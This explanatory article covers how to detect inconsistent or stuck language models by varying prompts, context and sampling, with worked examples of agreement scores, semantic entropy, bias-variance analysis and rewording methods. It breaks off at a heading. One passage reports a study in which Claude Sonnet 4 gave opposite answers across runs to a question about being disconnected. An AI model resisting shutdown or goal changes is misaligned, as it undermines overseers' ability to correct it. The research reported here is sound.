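# Detecting inconsistent or stuck language models by varying prompts, context and sampling

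## What is varied, and how disagreement is counted

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Its replies are inconsistent. A model can solve an algebra problem and then get it wrong when somebody moves the equation above the question or asks again. Models also get stuck. A reply may repeat one passage until it reaches the length limit. An agent, a model that can call tools such as a search engine or a database, may keep sending the same failing request.

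A wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so a single reply gives a person without an answer key little evidence of whether it is correct. A common remedy is to run the task several times, changing the wording, format, context or sampling while keeping the correct answer the same, and compare the results. Each run is called a variant. A disagreement signal is a number computed from the variants' answers and used as an estimate of uncertainty. Its meaning depends on why the answers differ, and some differences come from the way a model writes.

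### How a model writes an answer

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and for the Claude models it comes to about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, describes the process. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens and computes a score for each one, given the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a decoder picks one token, and the program appends that token to the text and runs the model again. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible passages of 20 tokens. A different pick early on can change the rest of the answer.

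The decoder's main setting is the temperature, T. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which z(v) is the score of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

probability of v = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and more than 99.99% at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%. The scores can't be divided by zero, so when T is set to zero, software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. When T is above zero, the decoder picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

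### Why runs differ at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different texts even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. The best-documented case is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

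Rounding causes these differences between runs of the same prompt. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions matters. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. That size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the texts diverge from there.

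He rejects the popular explanation that replies differ because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results down to the last bit. With routines that keep the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these routines increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

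Outputs with different wording can still agree, as when one gives a location as Queens and another as New York City, which includes Queens. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) compared differences in wording with differences in meaning over 50 greedy runs of each case. Exact text matching found differing outputs about 1% to 7% of the time, depending on the workload. An LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether two answers mean the same, found the outputs equivalent more than 99% of the time.

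Agent runs can differ even under greedy decoding. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, compared 180 pairs of greedy runs and found identical raw output in only 100. Of the other 80 pairs, 43 differed from the first step, and in some the agent took a different route to the same tools. A preliminary check on one simple task had shown no difference, so a single successful repeat is weak evidence that a setup is deterministic.

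Users cannot set the temperature on many current commercial models. Google ignores the setting on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and plans to return an error on later generations. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn of the same for Claude Haiku 5.5. Users can still send these models the same prompt many times, but the provider chooses how random the sampling is.

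### Five things to vary

Chance variation comes free. The rest a tester has to introduce, and there are five usual places to do it:

- Wording: the customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".
- Format and option order: the answer choices appear in a table, or choices A and C trade places.
- Language: the question arrives in Chinese, with every number and formula unchanged.
- Surrounding context: the same question comes after thirty pages of unrelated documents.
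- Sampling: the program sends the identical prompt seven times at temperature 0.7.

Changing the wording while keeping the meaning is rewording, or paraphrasing. Sending the identical prompt again with random sampling is resampling.

Rewording a question can change its correct answer if a careless rewrite drops a condition, so a model may be right to answer the two versions differently. Resampling avoids this risk because the question stays the same. With agents, the correct answer can also change because the environment changes between runs. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, web pages and clock time among the things that a random seed cannot keep constant. If an order ships between two runs, a different refund decision may be correct in the second, in which case the runs are not variants of the same task. Replaying recorded tool outputs avoids this problem.

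### One doubtful answer, or a whole test set

Variants serve two purposes, and a measure of disagreement that suits one may be useless for the other. The first is to check a model's answer to a single question when there is no answer key. If the answers to a few variants vary widely, the user passes the question to a person or a stronger model. The second is to estimate how dependable a model is in general, using a test set with known answers.

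Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pursue the second purpose in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, testing 15 models on two benchmarks. They distinguish consistency, measured by repeating runs under identical conditions, from robustness, measured by changing prompts and environments. The subscription example above is theirs. To score consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. With five runs of a task, an agent scores 1 if all succeed and 0.36 if four do. An even split between success and failure scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because they chose to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

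Their measure of prompt robustness is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the ratio stays at 1 even though twenty outcomes have changed. The ratio may be acceptable as a summary of the model, but it can't be used to tell which answer to doubt.

### Counting the pairs that match

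The simplest signal for a single question is pairwise agreement, which is the fraction of all possible pairs of answers that match. With n answers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so seven answers make 21 pairs.

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, print a worked case. Their interest is in whether disagreement within one model predicts how hard other models find a problem, but the arithmetic is the same for any use. The problem concerns a complex number z that satisfies 12|z|² = 2|z + 2|² + |z² + 1|² + 31, and it asks for z + 6/z. The correct choice is E, which stands for −2. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the original right. It then answered seven rewordings at temperature zero:

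| What changed | Answer read from the reply |
|---|---|
| Different words in the question | E |
| Equation placed before the question | A |
| Equivalent notation | E |
| Outline with headings | A |
| Dialogue between two speakers | unreadable |
| Answer choices in a table | A |
| Chinese translation | unreadable |

The seven answers are two Es, three As and two that are unreadable. The Es make one matching pair and the As make three, so 4 of the 21 pairs match and agreement is 0.19. Bao and colleagues never let an unreadable answer match anything, even another unreadable one, so that missing answers cannot inflate the score. Dropping the two unreadable answers would leave five answers and 10 pairs, of which the same 4 match, and agreement would be 0.40.

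The signal has therefore doubled even though the model has done nothing different. Neither rule is obviously wrong. An unreadable result may mean that the model never reached an answer, which is a real failure, or that the extraction program could not parse the answer, which is a fault in the test. Bao and colleagues use both rules. They keep the denominator at 21 for agreement but discard missing samples when they compute semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings.

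The first answer here was right, but a majority vote would have replaced it with A, which is wrong. Low agreement is a reason to check again, but it doesn't identify the correct answer.

The agreement score also depends on which answers are counted. On another problem in the same study, Qwen3-8B got the original wrong and all seven rewordings right. Agreement among the rewordings alone is 1, and a user who saw only that number would have kept the wrong answer. Including the original lowers agreement to 0.75, because only 21 of the 28 pairs match.

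### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well such a signal catches errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that always ranks wrong answers above right ones scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Four problems from Bao and colleagues show how AUROC is calculated. The error score is 1 minus agreement. Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong on two problems, with error scores of 0.86 and 0, and right on the other two, with scores of 0.81 and 0. That makes four pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 0.86 scores higher than both right answers, which earns two points. The wrong answer at 0 ties with one right answer, which earns half a point by the usual convention, and scores lower than the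 other, which earns none. The AUROC is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. Bao and colleagues picked these four problems to show every combination of right or wrong with stable or unstable, so this figure doesn't measure how well the method works in general.

With only seven variants, disagreement can take only a few values, and many questions score exactly 0 whether the model's answer is right or wrong. A detector based on this score cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones among these tied questions.

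### Inconsistent is not the same as stuck

An inconsistent model gives different answers to variants of one task. A stuck model gives the same wrong answer each time, or repeats the same passage or tool call within a run. Measuring disagreement detects inconsistency but can miss a stuck model, since seven identical wrong answers have an agreement of 1. Rabanser and colleagues measure how similar an agent's actions are across runs. An agent that makes the same futile database call twenty times in every run would get a perfect score on these measures too, because the sequences are identical.

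A reply that repeats itself until it hits the length limit may contain no readable answer, and agreement then depends on how the tester counts missing answers. If all seven variants end that way, agreement is 0 under the rule of Bao and colleagues, 1 if two missing answers count as a match, and cannot be calculated if the tester discards missing answers.

Lowering the temperature to reduce randomness and eliminate disagreement may cause a model to get stuck. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that a setting below the default of 1.0 may cause looping.

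Researchers differ over how to use repeated runs. Some hold that repeating the identical prompt is enough, because a model that is unsure will give different answers. Others reply that a model can answer consistently under one phrasing but not another, so the tester has to reword the question. More sceptical researchers attribute much of the reported disagreement between answers to scoring programs that parse answers incorrectly or count equivalent ones as different. There is also a case for asking a second model, because repetition will not expose a mistake that a model makes every time.

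## The case for repeating the same prompt

When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a language model may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and incorrectly answer KRAS G12D on the next, even though the prompt is the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use this example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) to explain confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on something irrelevant, such as the random seed.

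When a model has learned a fact firmly, it puts nearly all of its probability on one answer, and nearly every run gives that answer. When it hasn't, it spreads the probability over several plausible answers, and repeated runs give different ones. A tester can detect this variation by sampling the same prompt a few more times, without an answer key, labelled examples of past mistakes or access to the model's internals. The tester also doesn't need to reword the question, which could change the correct answer.

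### From voting to semantic entropy

Researchers repeated prompts to improve a model's answers before they did so to detect bad ones. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the usual practice was to take one greedy run. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) replaced that run with a vote among several sampled chains, keeping the most common final answer regardless of the steps that led to it. On four models, the largest with 540 billion parameters, voting beat the single greedy run on every arithmetic and common-sense task tested. The winning answer's share of the vote can also serve as a confidence score.

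Voting works when a program can match the answers, as it can with numbers. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, handles free text. It compares the answer being tested with several sampled ones and measures whether they support it, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which the *Nature* paper later revised.

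Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it rises as more outcomes share it. Computing entropy directly over strings of text gives misleading results, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although 90% of the probability is now on the right city. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

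### The algorithm, worked on ten answers

The method has four steps.

1. Sample. The program sends the same prompt several times, ten in the *Nature* experiments, at temperature 1. A low temperature would hide the scatter, because the decoder would nearly always pick the likeliest token. Farquhar and colleagues do take one extra answer at 0.1, as the model's best attempt, and they use the other ten to predict whether that one is right.
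2. Test for mutual entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "On 1 October 1998" entails "in 1998", but "in 1998" does not entail "on 1 October 1998". Two answers count as the same only if each entails the other, given the question. A second model makes this decision. The *Nature* paper used GPT-3.5, while Kuhn and colleagues used a much smaller classifier, which matched their own hand labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.
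3. Group. The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if it matches and starts a new one if it doesn't.
4. Compute the entropy over groups, where p(C) is the probability of group C and ln is the natural logarithm:

semantic entropy = − Σ p(C) ln p(C)

If the provider reveals token probabilities, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Otherwise, it uses each group's share of the samples. This method, called discrete semantic entropy, performed about as well.

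Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the discrete version gives

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80

With ten samples, the value ranges from 0, when all ten mean the same thing, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten differ in meaning.

Entropy and pairwise agreement can rank the same questions differently, and a threshold tuned for one won't carry over to the other. Suppose ten answers to one question split 7-2-1 by meaning, and ten answers to another split 5-5. The even split has lower entropy (0.69 against 0.80), which makes it the less uncertain case. But it also has fewer matching pairs (20 of 45 against 22), which makes it the more uncertain case by pairwise agreement. The rankings differ because entropy gives more weight to the number of different meanings, while agreement gives more weight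 to the size of the largest group.

Most practical problems arise in step 2. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The entailment test put these in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. The test can also group answers that differ in meaning. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford research group behind the paper, describes a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. The system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", which is a different answer in that context. The post recommends checking some real groupings before using the method in production. It also estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer, with about five samples plus the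 comparisons.

### The *Nature* experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five datasets, for 30 combinations in total. The models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school-level arithmetic, and the researchers used 400 test questions from each. The models answered in full sentences, and the researchers scored each detector on how well it separated wrong answers from right ones.

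Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Ordinary entropy, computed over strings rather than meanings, scored 0.691. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking it whether the proposed one is true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

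The gap of about 0.1 between semantic and ordinary entropy is good evidence for grouping answers by meaning, since both use the same samples. The evidence on how many errors are guesses is weaker. The researchers removed the reading passages that normally come with some of these questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study with them. Without the passages, a model has to answer from memory, which is when guessing is most likely. A user who asks about a supplied document may see a different mix of errors.

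The paper also argues that confabulations must be a main category of error, because the trained classifier could in principle catch other kinds too and still did worse. This inference is shaky because the classifier may have been a poor detector. It was a simple one, trained on 400 examples per dataset.

A smaller experiment extended the method to paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and the researchers extracted 150 factual claims from them. A model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and the program averaged the entropy over the questions. Resampling whole biographies would not have worked, because one version might begin with the person's family and the next with their career. The method beat both baselines on AUROC, but it was not pure resampling, because it tested each claim with more than one question.

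### Newer models and longer answers

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods on four models newer than those in the *Nature* paper: two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They drew 500 questions from each of four datasets and took five samples per question at temperature 1. On the three datasets with open questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.761, and SelfCheckGPT, which needs no grouping step, had 0.783. On the fourth, which was multiple choice, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.692, while a method that has the model explain every option and compare the explanations had 0.858.

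The drop from 0.790 to 0.761 is hard to interpret because the questions, models and number of samples all changed. In a test on one of the Qwen3 models, taking more samples generally improved the ranking of answers, so five samples may understate how well the method can work. Semantic entropy did worst on GPT-5-mini, averaging 0.717 over the three open datasets, against 0.769 to 0.779 for the other three models. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its phrasing more, which makes answers harder to match. Its scores are also noisier, because it gets roughly 95% of the questions right on one dataset and the AUROC there depends on about 25 wrong answers.

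A more serious challenge is that repetition may be unnecessary. One method in the comparison prompts the model, in a single run, to list candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, including one for "none of the above". It scored 0.771, slightly higher than semantic entropy with five samples. But repeating the prompt five times and combining the results raised its score to 0.825, just below the best method's 0.826 on open questions. Several runs therefore still work better than one, although counting disagreements between them is no longer the best way to use them.

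Long answers are a harder test, because a mistake in an early step can carry through to the end. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models on science and mathematics questions. The average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest dataset to 2,403 on the hardest, GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The researchers sampled each prompt ten times and compared how well four confidence scores were calibrated, rather than how well they ranked answers. A score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

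Only one of the four was well calibrated: answer consistency, the share of the samples that reach a given final answer. In the 7-2-1 example it would give the most common answer a confidence of 0.7. The other three read a confidence off a single response, and each failed in its own way:

- When the researchers asked for a probability, the models nearly always gave one of a few high numbers.
- When they asked whether the answer was true, many models put almost all the probability on "true".
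- A method that multiplies the confidence of every token fell towards zero on any long response, right or wrong.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the good result for self-reported probabilities in Wang and Zhang's comparison, because the prompts differed. Müller and colleagues asked for one number after the answer was finished, while Wang and Zhang got their good result by asking for a distribution over rival answers. Wang and Zhang also found single numbers badly calibrated when they took them from one run.

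The responses were long, but each ended in a short answer, either a number or a verdict on one multiple-choice option, so a program could group the answers reliably. The result supports resampling for long reasoning that ends in a checkable answer, but it provides little evidence about essays or research summaries, where it is hard to decide whether two responses agree. Müller and colleagues add that, even with perfect grouping, the method would fail if a question had several valid readings or if the model made the same mistake every time.

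### What scatter can measure

A standard identity from statistics shows exactly how much of a model's error resampling can detect:

average error = squared bias + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how far individual runs fall from that average. Textbooks usually apply the bias-variance decomposition to many models trained on different data. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies it to many runs of one fixed model.

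Take a multiple-choice question with options A to D, and suppose that ten runs give A seven times, B twice and C once. Write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The average answer is then (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0). Measuring error as squared distance, one of the versions that Hägele and colleagues use, gives these results:

| Correct option | Squared bias | Variance | Average error | Variance as a share of error |
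|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 77% |
| B | 1.14 | 0.46 | 1.60 | 29% |
| C | 1.34 | 0.46 | 1.80 | 26% |
| D | 1.54 | 0.46 | 2.00 | 23% |

The variance is the same in every row because it depends only on the answers. A tester can therefore compute it without knowing which option is correct, which is impossible for bias. Pairwise agreement measures nearly the same thing. Of the 45 pairs of runs here, 23 disagree, and 23/45 is the variance multiplied by 10/9, which corrects for never pairing a run with itself.

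Squared bias can't be negative, so the average error is always at least as large as the variance. If a question has one correct answer and the runs give different answers, some of them must be wrong. But ten identical answers can all be wrong, even though their variance is zero. Sebastian Farquhar made the same point in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the *Nature* paper: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

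The identity also explains why voting helps and when it backfires. With many runs of this model, the vote settles on A. This raises accuracy on the question from 70% to nearly 100% if A is correct, but lowers it from 20% to nearly zero if B is correct. Voting removes the scatter but not the bias, and the user no longer sees any disagreement that would suggest an error.

### How much of the error is scatter

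Resampling is more useful when variance makes up more of a model's error. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence, and calculate it by dividing the total variance over a set of questions by the total error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes on every run, to 1, when all of the error comes from inconsistency between runs.

Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as total error falls. Suppose squared bias is 0.30 and variance is 0.10 in one model, and both are 0.05 in a better one. Error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%.

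The study covers Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a general-knowledge test;
- 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the result;
- questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down or having its goals changed.

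Each question or task had at least 30 runs. In a check with 100 runs of o3-mini, the averages over all questions settled after about 30 runs. The estimate for a single question may not have settled by then, since further runs can still produce rare answers.

On all three kinds of task, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every run when asked one question about being disconnected, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

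Questions that take longer tend to be harder, so difficulty could explain the trend. To test this, the researchers split each question's runs at the median length for GPQA and at the median number of actions for SWE-bench. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, with little difference in accuracy. Difficulty can't explain that gap, because both halves contain runs of the same question. This doesn't prove that length causes error-incoherence, because a mistake may make a run longer. Consistent with this, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers raised the amount of reasoning a model was allowed.

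Larger models gave mixed results. Within the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, although the researchers describe that trend as noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. In a separate toy experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. These networks had at most 5 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about commercial models.

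If the trend with length holds for newer models, repeated runs would expose a larger share of the error on long, hard tasks. This would strengthen the case for resampling, since people need it most on those tasks.

Averaging the runs reduces that error too. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities it gave each option, in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and the bias did not change. In the 7-2-1 example, averaging ten runs would cut the variance from 0.46 to 0.046. The error would fall from 0.60 to 0.19 if A is correct, but only from 1.60 to 1.19 if B is correct. Averaging is often impractical for agents that act in the world, because nobody can undo an action and try again from the same state.

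### A fault tied to one wording

For each multiple-choice question from GPQA and MMLU in this study, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples at the start of the prompt and took three samples with each. The variance across these 30 runs therefore includes the effect of changing the prompt. The safety questions are cleaner evidence for resampling, because all 30 runs used the same prompt.

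The distinction matters because variance over several prompts has two parts:

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance between the prompts' average answers

The main objection to relying on repeats of one prompt is that they measure only the first part. In the algebra problem described earlier, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer, E, to the original question and the wrong answer, A, when the equation came first. Those were single greedy runs. If each layout produced its answer every time, even with random sampling, ten repeats of the second layout would give ten As, with an entropy of 0 and an agreement of 1, and the user would accept a wrong answer with full confidence. Five runs of each layout would give five Es and five As, with an entropy of 0.69. The mistake is therefore a bias for a user who repeats one prompt, and it appears as variance only when the prompt changes.

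Defenders of resampling can argue that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't guessing, so a test for guessing is right to pass it. That is consistent with the definition of confabulation, but the user still has a wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues themselves suggest extending semantic entropy to rephrased questions, as a form of cross-examination.

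## The case for rewording the question

The rapper Jay-Z is about 17 years older than Kendrick Lamar. When Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, asked GPT-3 whether Jay-Z would reach 60 first, it wrongly answered "No", with a probability of 92%. They then asked the same thing in four other ways. If "Yes" and "No" share all the probability, the results were:

| Probability of "No" | Question |
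|---|---|
| 92% | Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar? |
| 17% | Is it likely that Jay-Z will turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar does? |
| 97% | Will Jay-Z hit the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar does? |
| 6% | Before Kendrick Lamar, will Jay-Z reach the age of 60? |
| 95% | Is it possible that Jay-Z will turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar? |

The model gives a firm answer to every version, but the answers conflict. If a user who has the first answer repeats the original question four more times, there is a 72% chance (0.92⁴) that all four replies are "No" and the mistake goes unnoticed. If they instead use those four calls to ask each rewording once, that chance is below 1%.

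The argument for rewording depends on cases like this, where a model answers consistently on one wording but inconsistently across wordings, so only changing the input exposes the problem. Gao and colleagues picked this question to illustrate their method, so the example shows only that such cases exist. Whether rewording is worthwhile depends on how common they are and how many correct answers it disrupts.

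### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as in the toss of a fair coin, and remains no matter how much one learns. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair.

Gao and colleagues apply this division to language models. In their account, aleatoric uncertainty arises because a prompt can have many valid replies, and resampling measures it. Epistemic uncertainty arises from gaps in what the model has learned, and it shows when a small change in the input alters the output. Wang and Zhang use the same division to classify methods, but they say only that resampling focuses more on the aleatoric part.

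The split doesn't hold up well in this form. Sotorasib has one target, so when a model names KRAS G12C on one run and KRAS G12D on the next, the variation comes from missing knowledge. Resampling detects that variation. Semantic entropy also removes much of the variety that Gao and colleagues call aleatoric, because it groups answers with the same meaning before measuring their spread.

Rewording also does not isolate missing knowledge. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two right answers, and a model that has learned both may answer "Tbilisi" to one wording and "Atlanta" to another. In the algebra problem described earlier, Qwen3-8B solved the original but failed when the equation came first. It evidently could do the algebra, so the failure looks like trouble with reading the problem or applying what it knew, which neither category describes well.

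The arithmetic that divides total variance into a part within each prompt and a part between prompts still holds. For the five Jay-Z questions, 29% of the variance lies within the wordings and 71% between them, though this split doesn't explain the variation. To separate the two parts, a tester needs several rewordings and several samples of each. With only one sample per rewording, a changed answer could come from the new wording or from random sampling.

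### Scoring a grid of questions and answers

The first rewording methods for modern chat models date from 2023 and 2024. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) began with questions on which a model repeats its mistake. In the paper's example, a model asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" repeatedly says no and gives false divisors such as 7 and 13, but it correctly says yes when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?"

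Their method takes the original question and answer and tests them in five steps:

1. A model writes k rewordings of the question. The experiments used ten.
2. A second prompt asks whether each rewording means the same as the original, and the program discards any that don't.
3. The model under test answers each rewording n times. The results form a matrix with one row per rewording and one column per sample.
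4. A language model compares each question-and-answer pair in the matrix with the original pair, and gives 0 if they mean the same and 1 if they don't.
5. The program averages these values over the whole matrix.

score = (1 / kn) × the sum of all the values in the matrix

Suppose the original answer is "No, 3691 is not prime", and three rewordings with two samples each produce "prime" five times and "not prime" once. Five of the six answers contradict the original, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83, which is a strong warning.

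Comparing question-answer pairs rather than answers alone matters because rewording a question can reverse the expected answer. For example, answering "Yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" is consistent with answering "No" to "Does 3691 have a factor other than 1 and itself?".

Comparing the answers to the rewordings with the answer to the original question also matters. On the problem where Qwen3-8B got only the original wrong, its answers to the rewordings agreed with one another, so checking that agreement would not reveal the error. The SAC3 score, which compares those answers with the original one, would be 1, its maximum.

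To save money, Zhang and colleagues set n to 1 in their experiments, which leaves a single column. They found that accuracy gains faded after about five rewordings and suggest using two to four. The full version of SAC3 adds answers from a second model.

### Changing the prompt and the temperature together

SPUQ, the method of Gao and colleagues, changes more than the wording. The tester can choose any of three changes to the prompt:

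- One call to ChatGPT produces several paraphrases of the question.
- The program adds meaningless tokens, such as a line break or an extra question mark.
- The program swaps the system message, the standing instruction that comes before the user's text, for a similar one.

The tester can also raise the temperature or draw it at random. The model then answers the original prompt and each altered one, and the program computes a confidence score:

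confidence = Σ w(i) × s(i) / Σ w(i)

Here s(i) is the similarity between the original answer and answer i, and w(i) is the similarity between the original prompt and prompt i. The weights reduce the influence of rewordings that differ greatly from the original prompt. In the Jay-Z example, two of the four new answers match the first one, so equal weights give a confidence of 0.50. If the two conflicting answers came from prompts with a weight of 0.9, and the two matching ones from prompts with a weight of 0.6, confidence would fall to 1.2/3.0, or 0.40.

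SPUQ can also ignore the similarity between answers and average a confidence value that the model gives for each one.

Gao and colleagues tested five GPT and PaLM models on four question-answering datasets. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. SPUQ cut this error by about half on average compared with the baselines. On a summarisation task with ChatGPT, the error was 0.406 with plain sampling and 0.209 with SPUQ.

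It is unclear how much of this gain comes from rewording. SPUQ could raise the temperature, while the plain-sampling baseline kept the original setting, and Gao and colleagues' results show that a higher temperature improves calibration. In one test, they tuned SPUQ for GPT-4 five times, each time on a different small set of questions. Two of the five runs selected the same large temperature increase, one with paraphrases and the other with meaningless tokens such as stray punctuation. Their calibration errors were 0.102 and 0.103, so paraphrasing did no better than meaningless tokens in that case.

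Calibration can also improve without helping users catch more errors. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer. Lowering every score to 60% removes the calibration error, but the user still can't tell which answers to doubt.

### Rewording as added noise

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, offer a mathematical account of why rewording works. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, and let d be the amount by which the model's internal score for A exceeds its score for B. The model's probability for A is then

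p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B, where p is the probability it assigns to A and d is the logit of A minus the logit of B. Under greedy decoding, a user sees A every time if d is positive, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. Suppose also that each rewording shifts d by a random amount, e, so the model answers A whenever d + e is above zero. If e follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with mean 0 and scale 1, the probability of this is exactly p. The share of rewordings that produce A therefore estimates p, which a commercial provider may keep hidden.

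With random sampling there are two sources of noise. Yang and colleagues treat them as adding up in the usual way for independent noise, so that the combined scale is

s = √(s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ comes from sampling and s₂ from rewording. The share of answers that are A is then approximately

0.5 + (p − 0.5) / s

If p is 0.9 and both scales are 1, s is 1.41 and the share falls from 0.90 to 0.78. This effect, which Yang and colleagues call tempering, makes an overconfident model less confident.

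This theory supports rewording less than it first appears to. Because the noise has a mean of zero, the model's most likely answer stays the most likely, so a consistent mistake remains the majority answer. If the noise also has the same scale for every question, tempering shrinks all the confidence scores by the same rule and preserves their order. With only ten answers per question, rewording could still help by breaking ties among questions that would otherwise all score 10 out of 10, but so could a higher temperature. Rewording can find errors that a higher temperature would miss only if some wordings systematically push the model towards one answer. That seems to have happened with 3691, but the equations don't include this effect.

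### What rewording costs in accuracy

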